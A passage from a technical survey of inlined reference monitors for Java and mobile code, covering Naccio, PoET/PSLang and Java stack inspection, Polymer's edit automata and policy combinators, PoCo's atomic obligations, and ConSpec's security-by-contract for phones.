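The University of Virginia's *Platform Interfaces*, a page on the project's website, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same example. It recommends describing every library method that affects resources, so that Naccio can distinguish the library's own reading of a font file from a program's attempt to open a file. In the thesis, Evans instead suggests a policy that forbids file access in general but allows the program to read files in the system's font directory. This is the safest of the three approaches, because the checks still apply while the font loads.

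Some of the work can be automated. Java programs can reach files and the network only through *native methods*, library routines written in machine code instead of bytecode. The project built a tool that traces which library methods can lead to a native one, and it ruled out about half of the library. People had to examine the rest by hand, which the University of Virginia page calls "somewhat tedious", and they covered only part of the library.

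All of this adds to the TCB, which Evans acknowledged was far larger than he wanted. It includes the platform interface, the Java library beneath it and the prototype itself. The prototype has about 40,000 lines, compared with roughly 8,000 for SASI on Java. Evans considered a TCB of this size acceptable for home users and small businesses but not for security-critical systems.

Evans proposed finding errors in a platform interface by writing a second one for a lower level of the same system, such as the Windows kernel. If the two interfaces produced different resource operations for the same library call, at least one would be wrong. He left this as future work.

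## PoET and PSLang: Java's stack inspection rebuilt as an inlined monitor

PoET (Policy Enforcement Toolkit) is the rewriter that Erlingsson and Schneider built after SASI, and PSLang (Policy Specification Language) is the language for its policies. PoET works only on Java bytecode. In *IRM Enforcement of Java Stack Inspection*, Erlingsson and Schneider (2000) tested it by enforcing Java's built-in access-control policy with an inlined monitor instead of Java's own mechanism. They had already rebuilt part of the Java 1.1 Security Manager with SASI, but Java 1.2 had since introduced a more demanding policy, which required examining every routine still in progress to decide each request, a procedure known as *stack inspection*.

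### How stack inspection works

When one routine calls another, the computer keeps a record of the caller so that it can return there. Each record is a *frame*, and the frames form the *call stack*, with the newest on top. The stack therefore shows which callers the current routine is working for.

Early versions of Java trusted all local code and gave applets very few rights. A library routine had to check whether an applet had called it. Gong and Schemers (1998), in *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2*, explain that this was fragile because a routine often has to check its caller's caller too, and so on down the stack. Their design, which Sun Microsystems built into Java 1.2, sorts code into *protection domains* by where it came from and who signed it. A policy file gives each domain its permissions. For example, it might let applets from one web page read and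 write temporary files and connect only to certain hosts. Java's own library belongs to a system domain, which has every permission.

Before a sensitive action, the library asks for a check, which goes through the frames from newest to oldest:

1. If the frame's domain lacks the permission, the check fails.
2. If the domain has the permission and the frame has declared itself *privileged*, the check succeeds at once and ignores all older frames.
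3. Otherwise the check moves on to the next frame. If none remain, it succeeds.

Suppose an applet with no permission to read files calls a library routine, `drawText`, to display some text. `drawText` calls `loadFont`, which calls `openFile` to read a font from the disk. The applet shouldn't be able to read files, but the library can't draw the text without the font. `loadFont` therefore opens the file inside a *privileged block*, a stretch of code in which it can use its own permissions even though the applet lacks them.

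| What happens | Frames, newest first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The applet opens a private file itself | `openFile`, applet | fails at the applet |
| The applet draws text, and `loadFont` has no privileged block | `openFile`, `loadFont`, `drawText`, applet | fails at the applet |
| The applet draws text, and `loadFont` uses a privileged block | `openFile`, `loadFont` (privileged), `drawText`, applet | succeeds at `loadFont` |
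| Inside the block, `loadFont` calls a method of the applet, which opens a file | `openFile`, applet, `loadFont` (privileged), `drawText`, applet | fails at the newer applet frame |

Stack inspection is meant to prevent a *confused deputy* attack, in which untrusted code gets a trusted routine to do something that the untrusted code may not do itself. If Java checked only the immediate caller of `openFile`, an applet could read any file that it could get a library routine to open. The last row shows that an applet also gains no permissions when more powerful code calls it.

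A privileged block suspends this protection, so whoever writes one must make sure callers cannot misuse it. If the applet could pass `loadFont` the name of any file on the disk, the check would still succeed. The same danger arose in Naccio's design, where one option was to exempt font loading from the checks.

Stack inspection also ignores routines that have already returned. *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) gives the example of a trusted routine that asks an applet for a file name and then displays that file. When the routine opens the file, the applet's frame is no longer on the stack, so the check succeeds even though the applet chose the file. History-based alternatives also take returned code into account, but Naumann and co-authors point out that they can block authorised code merely because less trusted code ran earlier.

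### Policies with variables

Schneider and colleagues specify an inlined monitor in three parts: security-relevant events, *security state* and *security updates*. The state is the information the monitor stores about earlier events. The updates are code that runs when an event occurs and can change the state, report a violation or block the operation.

PSLang is organised around events in this way, and its syntax resembles Java's, according to Payette and Lagoze (2013), in *Policy-Carrying, Policy-Enforcing Digital Objects*, which describes experiments with PoET from around 2000. The important change from SAL is that a policy can keep its state in typed variables, such as numbers and strings. With a string variable, the rule that had defeated SAL, which lets a program send messages only to the first server it contacted, takes a few lines. This is a sketch of such a policy, not exact PSLang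 syntax:

```
state
   String firstServer = null;

before call Network.connect (String server)
   if (firstServer == null)
      firstServer = server;
   else if (!server.equals (firstServer))
      halt ("Second server contacted.");
```

If the target first connects to `mail.example.org`, the update stores that name. A later connection to the same server passes the comparison, but if the target tries to reach `news.example.org`, the monitor halts it before it connects.

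The added power makes policies harder to check. A SAL policy is a short table that a person can check state by state, whereas an update is a small program that can contain ordinary programming mistakes. Such a mistake can stop a well-behaved target or let a forbidden action through.

PoET takes a policy and the target's compiled class files, disassembles the bytecode, and merges the policy's state and updates into it. It also analyses the program to protect the inserted code and make it faster. A special class loader then passes the rewritten classes to the virtual machine. As with SASI, the Java compiler is not part of the TCB. To enforce two policies, a user can run the target through PoET twice.

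### Carrying permissions along with each call

Erlingsson and Schneider wrote two formulations of stack inspection and generated a monitor from each. One monitor tracks the program's current permissions throughout execution, while the other computes them only when the library triggers a check.

The up-to-date version uses *security-passing style*, a technique from *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998). Callers pass every routine an extra argument that encodes what the routine may do at that moment, so a check can read the argument instead of inspecting the stack.

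Fournet and Gordon give rules for computing this information. Let *S* be the set of permissions that the policy grants to the running code, and let *D* be the subset of *S* that the code can use now.

- When the program enters code whose domain has the permissions *R*, *S* becomes *R* and *D* becomes *D* ∩ *R*.
- When code opens a privileged block for a set of permissions *R*, *D* becomes *D* ∪ (*R* ∩ *S*).
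- A check for permission *p* succeeds if *p* ∈ *D*.

In the font example, suppose there are two permissions, "screen" and "file". The system domain has both, and the applet has only "screen".

| Step | *D* afterwards |
|---|---|
| The program starts, fully trusted | {screen, file} |
| The applet runs | {screen} |
| The applet calls `drawText` | {screen} |
| `drawText` calls `loadFont` | {screen} |
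| `loadFont` opens a privileged block for "file" | {screen, file} |
| `loadFont` calls `openFile`, which checks for "file" | {screen, file}, so the check succeeds |

Without the privileged block, *D* would still be {screen} at the last step and the check would fail. If `loadFont` called back into the applet from inside the block, *D* would shrink to {screen} again. When `loadFont` returns, no code has to restore *D*, because `drawText` still has its own copy.

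Wallach and Felten derived the technique from a logic of access control. They treated each frame as a party that makes statements such as "access to this file is acceptable", and each call as one frame passing its beliefs to the next. They proved that a procedure for deciding whether access follows from these beliefs gives the same answers as stack inspection. They then showed that reordering or repeating frames in a chain of statements doesn't change the answer. With a finite number of domains and resources, this leaves only finitely many sets of beliefs, so a single extra argument can encode the current one.

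The result is a finite automaton with a stack. SASI's language could not fully express this policy because calls can nest to any depth and each return must restore the caller's permissions, which a finite list of states cannot track. Typed variables or extra arguments can keep track of these permissions.

Wallach and Felten noted that a program rewritten in security-passing style is ordinary bytecode and runs on any Java virtual machine, even one with no support for stack inspection. The virtual machine's compiler can also optimise the security code along with the rest of the program and remove the parts that have no effect. Wallach, Appel and Felten observed in *SAFKASI* that stack inspection hinders such optimisation. A compiler often merges a short routine into its caller to save the time of a call, but this removes a stack frame that a later check might need.

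### What each formulation makes expensive

Sun's engineers had faced the same choice for the virtual machine. Gong and Schemers call the two strategies *eager* and *lazy* evaluation. Eager evaluation updates the permissions whenever the program enters or leaves a domain, as security-passing style does. Lazy evaluation leaves calls unchanged and searches the stack when a check occurs. The two enforce the same policy, as Fournet and Gordon showed by proving that their rules for *D* correspond exactly to a lazy definition of stack inspection.

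| Operation | Security-passing (eager) | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | passes an extra argument and may compute a new *D* | no added work |
| Privileged block | computes a new *D* | marks the frame |
| Permission check | looks up one permission in *D* | visits frames and tests their domains |

Sun chose lazy evaluation because programs call routines far more often than they ask for checks. Any Java call might cross into another domain, so an eager system would mostly make updates that no check ever used.

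Gong and Schemers timed their lazy implementation on a workstation, using an unfinished version of Java 1.2 without a just-in-time compiler (which translates bytecode into machine code as the program runs). A check took about 175 microseconds with four frames on the stack and 334 microseconds with 22. The 22-frame check took 1,403 microseconds without shortcuts such as skipping the system domain and testing each remaining domain only once.

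An empty routine call on the same machine took 0.86 microseconds, far less than a check. But if security-passing style added even 0.1 microseconds to every call, the added time would exceed that of a 175-microsecond check after 1,750 calls. A program that only occasionally opens a file makes many more calls than that between opens.

Privileged blocks in Sun's version had an overhead of only two to three microseconds each after Sun reworked the implementation. The first implementation was in Java and recorded the blocks in a table indexed by thread. This was fast enough for file access checks but too slow for Java's debugging and reflection packages, so Sun moved the records into C code. An inlined monitor consists of bytecode, so it can't do the same unless it includes its own machine code.

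Despite this handicap, Erlingsson and Schneider found one of their two versions competitive with the implementation inside the virtual machine. Their summary does not name the version, but it was probably the lazy one, because it does its work at the same moments as Sun's implementation and adds no overhead to ordinary calls. The security-passing version adds overhead to every call for information that the program rarely uses. Fournet and Gordon later compared the two strategies and also judged that lazy evaluation appeared to lead to more efficient implementations.

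### Replacing a policy without changing the platform

The exercise showed that someone outside Sun could replace Java's built-in policy without a new version of Java. When Sun adopted stack inspection, it added about 5,000 lines of Java code and changed perhaps another 5,000, but it did not change the virtual machine.

Suppliers also disagreed about details of the policy. When a check reached the end of the stack without a decision, Sun and Microsoft allowed the action and Netscape refused it. When a program started a new thread (a second line of execution with its own stack), Sun and Microsoft gave it the permissions of the code that created it, while Netscape started it with no privileges enabled. With an inlined monitor, a user could choose between these variants by editing the policy. In principle, the user could also keep a policy after the supplier abandoned it, as Java's developers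 have since done with the Security Manager.

Stack inspection is a weaker test of PSLang as a language for new policies, because Java's developers had already decided the rule and where the library should invoke checks. PSLang's own designers then expressed the rule in PSLang, so their success is little evidence of how well others would manage.

Payette and Lagoze provide some evidence on this point. They worked in the same department at Cornell but were not part of PoET's team, and they used it in Fedora, a system for storing digital library objects. One object was a recorded computer science lecture, with these rules:

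- Anyone may see the catalogue description and slides 1 to 10.
- Only users with Cornell credentials may see slides 11 to 20.
- The high-resolution video requires Cornell credentials or a payment of five dollars.

The PSLang policy refers to the methods that deliver a lecture's slides and video. A list of file permissions would have been awkward, because the rules concern what a lecture offers its viewers, regardless of how Fedora stores it. When a request arrives, Fedora fetches the code that serves the object and sends it with the object's policy to PoET, which rewrites the code and loads it. PoET normally rewrote a program once, in advance, so Payette and Lagoze had to extend it. With this change, two lectures could share the same code but have very different policies.

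Payette and Lagoze also wanted an object to keep its policies when a user copied it to another machine. Inlining gave less protection there. An inlined monitor defends a computer against the program it runs, but here the computer's owner might be the attacker, and a skilled one could edit the bytecode to get around the checks. They thought such objects would need further protection, possibly through cryptography.

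Payette and Lagoze's experiments show that programmers other than PoET's designers could write working policies for an application the designers had not planned for. They hoped that authors and librarians would eventually write such policies. They did not report how long the lecture policy took to write, how many mistakes they made, or how much the checks slowed Fedora down.

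## Polymer: policies that make suggestions and can be combined

A PoET user can enforce two policies by running the target through the rewriter twice. If each policy can only allow an action or halt the program, they combine easily, because the program halts whenever either policy requires it. Policies with more possible responses are harder to combine. For example, one might require the user to confirm a download while another blocks it. Polymer, which Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2005) presented in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, treats each policy's response as a suggestion, so another policy can compare the suggestions and choose among them.

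### Monitors that edit a program's actions

The theory behind Polymer comes from *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003). Schneider's automaton can only cut off the target program's sequence of actions. An *edit automaton* transforms the sequence that the target attempts into the sequence that takes place. It can truncate the sequence by halting the target, suppress an action while letting the target continue, or insert an action that the target did not attempt.

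A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold actions back until it has enough information to judge them. Ligatti (2006), in *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring*, gives the example of a cash machine whose software must log every withdrawal before and after paying out. An acceptable run consists of complete transactions, each of the form `logBegin(n)`, `dispense(n)`, `logEnd(n)` with the same amount *n*.

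| The software attempts | The monitor's response | What takes place |
|---|---|---|
| `logBegin(20)` | suppresses it and stores the amount | nothing |
| `dispense(20)` | suppresses it | nothing |
| `logEnd(20)` | inserts the two suppressed actions, then accepts this one | `logBegin(20)`, `dispense(20)`, `logEnd(20)` |

If the software attempted `dispense(500)` after `logBegin(20)`, the monitor would halt it before the machine paid out. This rule is not a safety property, because a run that stops after `logBegin(20)` breaks it but two more actions would repair the run. A monitor that can only halt programs has to allow `logBegin(20)` for a withdrawal to succeed, and it can't prevent the software from stopping there.

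Ligatti proved that edit automata can enforce a class of rules called *renewal properties*. Under such a rule, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable. The proof requires that a computer can decide whether a finite run is acceptable, and that doing nothing is acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property, but some renewal properties, such as the cash machine rule, are not safety properties.

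The proof also assumes that the monitor can pretend to perform an action. This is possible in the cash machine because the software goes on to call `logEnd` whether or not any money has come out. It isn't possible when the target needs a response from outside. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email.

### Actions, suggestions and policies

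An *action* in Polymer is a call to a security-relevant method, together with its arguments and the object it acts on. Whoever sets up Polymer lists these methods in a file, and the rewriter inserts a hook into each one. When the target calls a listed method, the hook passes the action to a policy manager, which queries the current policy. Polymer inlines only the hooks and keeps the policy as a separate Java object in the same process, so an administrator can replace the policy while the target runs.

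Policies match actions against patterns. The pattern `<* java.io.FileInputStream.read(..)>` matches every `read` method of that class, whatever its arguments. In SASI, a policy author had to list each signature separately.

A policy responds to an action with one of six suggestions:

| Suggestion | What happens if Polymer follows it |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The action runs, and the policy takes no further interest in it. |
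| OK | The action runs, and the policy can update its records. |
| Insert | Another action runs first, and Polymer then queries the policy again about the original one. |
| Replace | The action does not run, and the target receives a return value that the policy supplies. |
| Exception | The action does not run, and the target receives an error that it can handle before continuing. |
| Halt | The action does not run, and the target stops. |

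Each policy has up to three methods. `query` takes an action and returns a suggestion. `accept` runs just before Polymer follows any suggestion other than "irrelevant". `result` runs after an approved or inserted action finishes, and receives its return value or error.

Ligatti's `Attachments` policy uses all three. It asks the user for confirmation before an email program creates a file of a dangerous type, such as one ending in `.exe`:

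1. The target tries to create `invoice.exe`. `query` suggests inserting a call that opens a confirmation window.
2. Polymer opens the window and passes the user's answer to `result`, which stores it.
3. Polymer calls `query` again about `invoice.exe`. It now suggests OK if the user agreed, and an exception otherwise.
4. `accept` clears the stored answer, so that the next dangerous file requires a new confirmation.

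### Why `query` must have no side effects

Polymer might not follow a policy's suggestion, because another policy may override it. `query` must therefore not change stored values, write to files or open windows.

A policy from *A Language and System for Composing Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2004) shows what would go wrong. It limits how many files the target may have open at once. Suppose the limit is three and `query` adds one to the count each time it approves a file. A second policy forbids opening anything in a private folder. When the target tries to open three private files, the first policy suggests OK and raises its count each time, but the second suggests an exception, so none of the files open. The count is now three with no files open, and the first policy will refuse a fourth file that both policies should allow.

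The published policy avoids this by changing its count only after a file has opened successfully, in a method named `result` in the 2005 version of Polymer. But Polymer relies on policy authors to write policies this way. The typing rules in Ligatti's formal model of the language allow a `query` method to change stored values.

### Abstract actions

A policy that logs incoming email must catch every method that can fetch a message. In JavaMail, Java's standard email library, Ligatti lists ten, spread across two mail protocols. Polymer lets an author group such methods into an *abstract action*, here called `GetMail`. Its `matches` method returns true for any of the ten, and its `convertResult` method puts their results into a common form:

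| Library method | What it returns | What a policy receives from `GetMail` |
|---|---|---|
| `IMAPFolder.getMessage` | one message | an array containing that message |
| `IMAPFolder.search` | an array of messages | the same array |
| `IMAPFolder.fetch` | nothing | the array of messages that the caller passed in |

The logging policy then needs only one case, for `GetMail`. An abstract action can also depend on a method's arguments, so an author could define one for opening any file outside the temporary folder. As with Naccio's wrappers, an omission in an abstract action's definition affects every policy that uses it.

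Bauer and colleagues considered abstract actions slightly more general than Naccio's platform interface, because abstract actions allow many-to-many relationships between library methods and abstract operations, while Naccio allows only many-to-one relationships. Abstract actions are also objects, so policies can pass them to other routines.

### Combining policies

A *policy combinator* is a policy that takes other policies as inputs and merges their decisions. The result is also a policy, so authors can combine it with others to build a tree of any size. Polymer comes with a library of combinators, and authors can write new ones in Java, although policies written in unrestricted Java are hard for tools to analyse.

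Bauer and colleagues used `Conjunction` most often. It enforces two policies at once by querying both and following the suggestion with the greater impact on the target. The order of impact is:

Irrelevant < OK < Replace < Exception < Halt

If one policy suggests OK and the other suggests halting, the target halts. If they suggest replacements with different values, neither replacement ranks above the other, so the combinator takes the least severe suggestion that ranks above both, which is to throw an exception.

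This rule is safe but can be inconvenient. The email policy described below adds "SPAM:" to the subject lines of suspicious messages and shortens long subjects. If separate policies made these changes, a suspicious message with a long subject would receive two different replacements, and `Conjunction` would raise an exception, even though a person could easily apply both changes. Bauer and colleagues put both changes in a single policy, which avoids the conflict but gives up some of the modularity that combinators are meant to provide.

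Insertions fall outside this order. If either policy suggests one, `Conjunction` performs it first, starting with the left-hand policy, and then queries both again. It does so even if the other policy suggests halting. A user may therefore have to confirm an action that the other policy then refuses.

Inserted actions are monitored too. If an inserted action calls a listed method, the hook in that method passes the call to the whole combined policy, just as it would for a call by the target. The other policy can therefore block the inserted action. It can also allow the action but update its own records, and then respond differently to the original action.

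Other combinators give one policy precedence:

- `TryWith` queries its first policy and follows the suggestion if it is irrelevant, OK or insert. Otherwise, it follows the second policy.
- `Dominates` follows its first policy on every action that this policy considers relevant. It consults the second policy only about the rest.

A *selector* enforces only one of its policies. Some selectors choose at the start, for example by checking whether the target carries a trusted digital signature, while others choose based on what the target does as it runs. Suppose an author combines a policy that allows files and windows with one that allows the network and windows. The target can open windows freely, but the first time it uses a file or the network, the selector commits to the policy that allows this, and the target can no longer use the other resource. This is stricter than the read-then-send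 rule because it also prevents reading after sending.

Other combinators add behavior to a single policy. `Audit` logs every action and the policy's suggestion for it, and `AutoUpdate` checks a remote site once a day for a new version of the policy.

### One connection under three combinators

Bauer and colleagues' email policy includes two rules about network connections. `ConfirmAndAllowOnlyHTTP` allows web connections if the user confirms them and refuses everything else. In Ligatti's thesis, `AllowOnlyMailPorts` allows connections to the standard email ports, logs each one, and raises an exception for any other port.

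Suppose the email program connects to port 993 to fetch mail, and the web policy responds with an exception. The outcome depends on the combinator, with the web policy as its first input:

| | `Conjunction` | `TryWith` | `Dominates` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web policy suggests | exception | exception | exception |
| Mail policy suggests | OK | OK | not queried |
| Combined suggestion | exception | OK | exception |
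| Policy whose `accept` runs | web | mail | web |
| Outcome | connection refused | connection opened and logged | connection refused |

Under `Conjunction`, neither kind of connection could open, because each policy blocks the kind the other allows. Bauer and colleagues chose `TryWith`, which allows both kinds and nothing else.

The example also shows why the mail policy writes its log entry in `accept`. Under `Conjunction`, the mail policy suggests OK but the connection never opens. If `query` wrote the entry, the log would record a connection that did not exist.

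### Insertions that loop

Because Polymer also monitors the actions that policies insert, a policy can trigger itself. Suppose a policy adds a line to `mail.log` before every file write:

1. The target tries to write to `draft.txt`, and the policy suggests inserting a write to `mail.log`.
2. The inserted write is itself a file write, so the policy suggests inserting another write to `mail.log`.
3. The same thing happens to that write, and so on without end. Nothing reaches either file.

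The solution is to wrap the policy in a *filter*, a combinator that hides certain actions from it. The filter responds "irrelevant" to any write to `mail.log`, so the first inserted write goes ahead. `result` then records that the log entry exists. When Polymer queries the policy again about `draft.txt`, the policy suggests OK.

However, the policy no longer monitors the target's own writes to `mail.log`, so the target could add false entries. To prevent this, the policy's author needs a filter that distinguishes the policy's writes from the target's. Bauer and colleagues wrote a modifier, `QueryCalls`, that makes this distinction for a related loop, in which `query` calls a method that the policy monitors. It inspects the call stack and lets an action through only if the call came from the policy's own `query` method.

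### Securing the Pooka email client

To test the design, Bauer and colleagues wrote a policy of about 1,800 lines for email programs that use JavaMail. They enforced it on one such program, Pooka, without having to read or change its roughly 50,000 lines of code.

One branch of the policy tree would suit any Java program. It prevents malicious use of class loading, reflection and system commands, and warns the user when memory is nearly full. The other branch is specific to email. If the program has a trusted signature, Polymer only logs its actions and keeps the policy up to date. Otherwise, it applies the network and attachment rules along with two larger policies:

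- `OutgoingMail` asks the user to confirm each message's recipients, so that a malicious program can't send mail unnoticed. It also logs the message, sends a copy to a backup address and adds contact details to the text.
- `IncomingMail` logs messages, edits subject lines and warns the user on opening a message with an attachment.

Some of these protections are approximate. `AllowOnlyMailPorts` checks only the port number, so a program could send anything to a server that listens on a mail port. Ligatti considered encoding the email protocols but judged that this would take a lot of engineering and slow the program down. He classifies the whole email policy as a safety property, so the case study tests how well Polymer combines policies, but not the rules beyond safety properties that edit automata can enforce.

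The rewriter took 107 seconds to add hooks to all 28,742 methods in Java's standard library packages. A user has to do this only once, because the hooks don't depend on the policy. Loading one of the program's own classes took an average of 12 milliseconds, twice as long as with Java's own loader, even before Polymer added any hooks to the class.

Bauer and colleagues give the time to transfer control to a policy and back as about 0.62 milliseconds, which they call very low. The figure matches a test in their 2004 report that timed the opening of a network socket:

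| Setup | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| No Polymer | 35.74 |
| Hooks present, but the policy regulates no actions | 36.36 |
| Hooks present, and the policy examines and allows every action | 38.64 |

If 0.62 milliseconds is right, it is a long time for a hook. According to the report, opening a file for writing takes only about a millisecond, so a hook there would add more than half to the time. On the 2.2 GHz test machine, 0.62 milliseconds is more than a million processor cycles, but the report attributes the transfer to just a couple of extra method calls. Much of the figure may be measurement noise, since it is a small difference between two much longer times.

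Bauer and colleagues give no overhead measurement for Pooka itself. They found the overhead hard to isolate because an email program spends much of its time waiting for the user, and they reported from experience that it was rarely noticeable. They also don't say how long the policy took to write. The language's designers wrote it themselves, as with PoET's stack inspection policies.

### The uncircumventability theorem

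*Composing expressive runtime security policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2009) proves an *uncircumventability theorem* for a formal model of Polymer. The theorem establishes complete mediation, which means that the monitor intercepts every security-relevant action the untrusted program attempts.

Ligatti's thesis shows how a language can provide this guarantee. Its model is a small functional language that keeps monitored functions separate from ordinary ones. A program can't call a monitored function *f* directly. To run *f* on an argument *v*, it must build the action act(*f*, *v*) and run that with the command `invk`. The rule for `invk` first applies the policy's `query` to the action and then does whatever the resulting suggestion requires. No other rule runs the body of *f*, so a program can't bypass the policy.

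Applying the guarantee to a real Java program requires several assumptions:

- The list of monitored methods is complete. If it omits a method that can send email, the theorem says nothing about that method.
- The target can't tamper with the monitor. The model is type-safe, and Polymer relies on Java's type safety for the same protection.
- The policy has finished starting up. While the model is still constructing the policy, a trivial one that allows everything is in force. Ligatti calls this gap unavoidable and warns policy authors about it.
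- The rewriter and virtual machine behave as the model does. Sun's virtual machine would not start if Polymer had modified the constructor of `Object`, the class on which all others build, and it resisted changes to three other methods. Its compiler also replaced calls to the square root method with machine code, which bypassed any hook inside that method.

The theorem also doesn't address whether a policy makes the right decision about the actions it sees.

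### Later work on composition

Combining policies correctly remained difficult. Suppose an author uses `Conjunction` to combine `Attachments` with a policy that lets the target write only to a downloads folder, and the target tries to create `invoice.exe` somewhere else. `Attachments` prompts the user, who agrees, and stores the answer. When Polymer queries both policies again, `Attachments` suggests OK but the folder policy suggests an exception. The exception takes precedence, so the target can't create the file the user just approved.

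In Ligatti's published code, `Attachments` clears the stored answer only in `accept`, and `Conjunction` now calls `accept` only for the folder policy, so the answer stays stored. If the target next creates `other.exe` in the downloads folder, `Attachments` approves it without asking, even though the user agreed to a different file. Each policy works correctly alone, and neither `query` method has side effects.

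*PoCo* addresses this kind of failure. Ferguson, Albright and colleagues wrote it at the University of South Florida, in a group that includes Ligatti. In *PoCo*, an *obligation* is the set of extra actions that a policy calls for, such as opening a confirmation window. An obligation is *atomic* if either all of its actions run or none do. Atomicity can extend to the decision that follows, so that if the user answers a question, the system must act on the answer.

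*Composition of Atomic-Obligation Security Policies*, a companion report by Ferguson, Albright and colleagues, compares earlier policy languages on nine features. Polymer has seven, more than any other, and lacks the two that concern atomic obligations.

Ferguson and colleagues also proved that no system can both have atomic obligations and let every policy respond to each action inside them. If a policy can change or block an action partway through an obligation, the obligation might not run as a whole. Polymer lets policies intervene at each action, so it can't guarantee atomicity.

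In PoCo, their own language, the decision comes earlier. Before an obligation runs, PoCo computes a map of the actions it might perform, and every policy votes on the obligation as a whole. Suppose one policy forbids downloads and displays a warning in a pop-up window, while another forbids pop-ups. Under PoCo's default rule, a single vote against an obligation blocks it, so the warning never appears. If the obligation does run, the other policies receive a list of what it did and can respond with obligations of their own.

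The map is only an approximation, because some details, such as a file name that the user will type, aren't available in advance. The author of each policy has to decide how it votes in such cases. Order also matters more than in `Conjunction`, because once one policy has set the final response to an action, no other policy can overwrite it. A policy can, however, check whether a response exists before it asks the user anything.

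PoCo doesn't prevent endless loops either. If one policy logs every network connection to a file and another reports every file write over the network, each will trigger the other forever. Ferguson and colleagues accepted this risk to keep the language fully general, so policy authors must avoid such loops themselves.

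## ConSpec: contracts for mobile applications

ConSpec (Contract Specification Language) is deliberately more restricted than PSLang, the language it grew out of, so that a phone can compare two sets of rules before a program runs. Aktug and Naliuka presented it in *ConSpec* (2007) as part of S3MS (Security of Software and Services for Mobile Systems), a European research project. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, S3MS aimed to open phones to applications from outside suppliers without compromising security or privacy.

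### Why a signature was not enough

What an application could do on phones of the time depended mainly on who had signed it. On Java phones, an application from a trusted supplier could do anything. For any other application, the phone prompted the user to approve each sensitive action, such as opening a web connection. Castrucci, Martinelli and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Java ME Security Support with Resource Usage Monitoring* that a user who tired of the prompts could approve an action permanently, which ended further control over it.

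Windows phones relied on signatures too. Desmet, Joosen and colleagues object in *Security by Contract on the .NET Platform* that a signature identifies where code came from but not what it does, and that a commercial certifier had already signed malicious software. Certification was also too expensive for many small developers.

Dragoni, Massacci and colleagues (2007) proposed *security-by-contract*, in which the signature covers a description of the application's behaviour. The developer writes this description, called the *contract*, as an upper bound on what the application will do. The phone owner's policy is an upper bound on what applications may do. If the policy permits everything the contract allows, the application can run without a monitor.

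Aktug and Naliuka illustrate this with a user, Alice, whose policy allows each application five text messages a day. One application, Weather, sends a single message each morning to request a forecast, and its contract limits it to that. Another, HappyBirthday, sends a message to every contact whose birthday it is. Its developer can't predict how many messages that will be, so its contract gives no number.

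When Alice installs an application, her phone goes through these steps:

1. It looks for evidence that the application keeps to its contract. This can be a signature from a third party that inspected both, or a mathematical proof that the phone can check. A developer who can't establish compliance by analysis can inline a monitor for the contract and, as in *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (2010), ship a proof that the monitor is correct.
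2. It compares the contract with Alice's policy, a step called *matching*. If the contract fits, the application runs unchanged.
3. If the contract doesn't fit, or there is no trustworthy contract, the phone inlines a monitor for Alice's policy.

Weather passes at step 2. HappyBirthday gets a monitor, which does nothing on a day with four birthdays but stops the application if it reaches a sixth message in one day.

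The last step lets the phone accept existing applications, whose developers never wrote contracts. The earlier steps only help if the phone can trust the contract. Having a third party inspect the code costs money, which was one of the complaints about ordinary certification.

### Writing a policy

This ConSpec policy allows five text messages in each run of an application:

```
MAXINT 10
MAXLEN 10
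SCOPE Session

SECURITY STATE
   int sent = 0;

BEFORE SmsMessage.SendSMS ()
PERFORM
   sent < 5 -> { sent = sent + 1; }
```

`MAXINT` and `MAXLEN` set the largest integer and the longest string the policy can use. `SCOPE` determines how long the monitor keeps its variables, and `SECURITY STATE` declares those variables, which can only be integers, strings or Booleans.

Each clause after that names a method and the types of its arguments. `PERFORM` introduces a list of *guarded updates*, each consisting of a condition (the guard), an arrow and some assignments. The monitor tests the guards from top to bottom and carries out the first update whose guard is true. If none is true, the event breaks the policy and the monitor terminates the target. An optional `ELSE` line covers all remaining cases.

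A `BEFORE` clause runs just before the method does. The policy above therefore counts a message even if the phone has no signal and the send fails. An `EXCEPTIONAL` clause, which runs when a method ends in an error, can correct the count:

```
EXCEPTIONAL SmsMessage.SendSMS ()
PERFORM
   sent > 0 -> { sent = sent - 1; }
```

This is safe only if an error always means that no message left the phone. Naccio required a similar choice between counting bytes before a write and counting them after it.

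An `AFTER` clause runs when a method returns normally, and its guards can use the returned value. Suppose the application has a method that asks the user for five more messages:

```
AFTER string answer = GUI.AskMore ()
PERFORM
   answer.equals ("Yes") -> { sent = 0; }
   ELSE -> { skip; }
```

The `ELSE` line is needed even though `skip` does nothing. Without it, no guard would be true when the user answered "No", and the monitor would terminate the application. Aktug and Naliuka's own example has this flaw. Their policy requires an application that has opened an existing file to get the user's approval before it connects to the network. The clause that handles the user's answer has a guard only for "Yes", so under the language's rules a "No" ends the program, even if the program would have continued without connecting.

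### From the policy to an automaton

Every ConSpec policy corresponds to exactly one security automaton. Each combination of values that the variables can take is a state, and the variables' initial values give the initial state. For the policy with only the `BEFORE` clause:

- *Q* = {0, 1, …, 10}, the possible values of `sent`;
- *q*₀ = 0;
- δ(*k*, send) = *k* + 1 if *k* < 5, and there is no transition if *k* ≥ 5.

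Five messages take the automaton from state 0 to state 5, where it rejects the sixth. States 6 to 10 exist only because `MAXINT` is 10, and the automaton never reaches them. The `EXCEPTIONAL` clause would add δ(*k*, send fails) = *k* − 1 for *k* ≥ 1.

ConSpec tests guards in a fixed order and permits only one `BEFORE` clause per method signature, so that the automaton is in only one state at a time. The automaton is finite, as in SAL, but the policy writer declares a variable instead of writing out every state.

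### What each scope has to store

The same rule has a different meaning under each of ConSpec's four scopes.

| Scope | Meaning of a five-message limit | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| `Object` | the application can send each message object five times | a separate count for each object, while the object exists |
| `Session` | five messages in each run of an application | one count, which starts again at 0 with each run |
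| `Multisession` | five messages over all runs of an application | one count per application, saved between runs |
| `Global` | five messages from all applications together | one saved count that all applications share |

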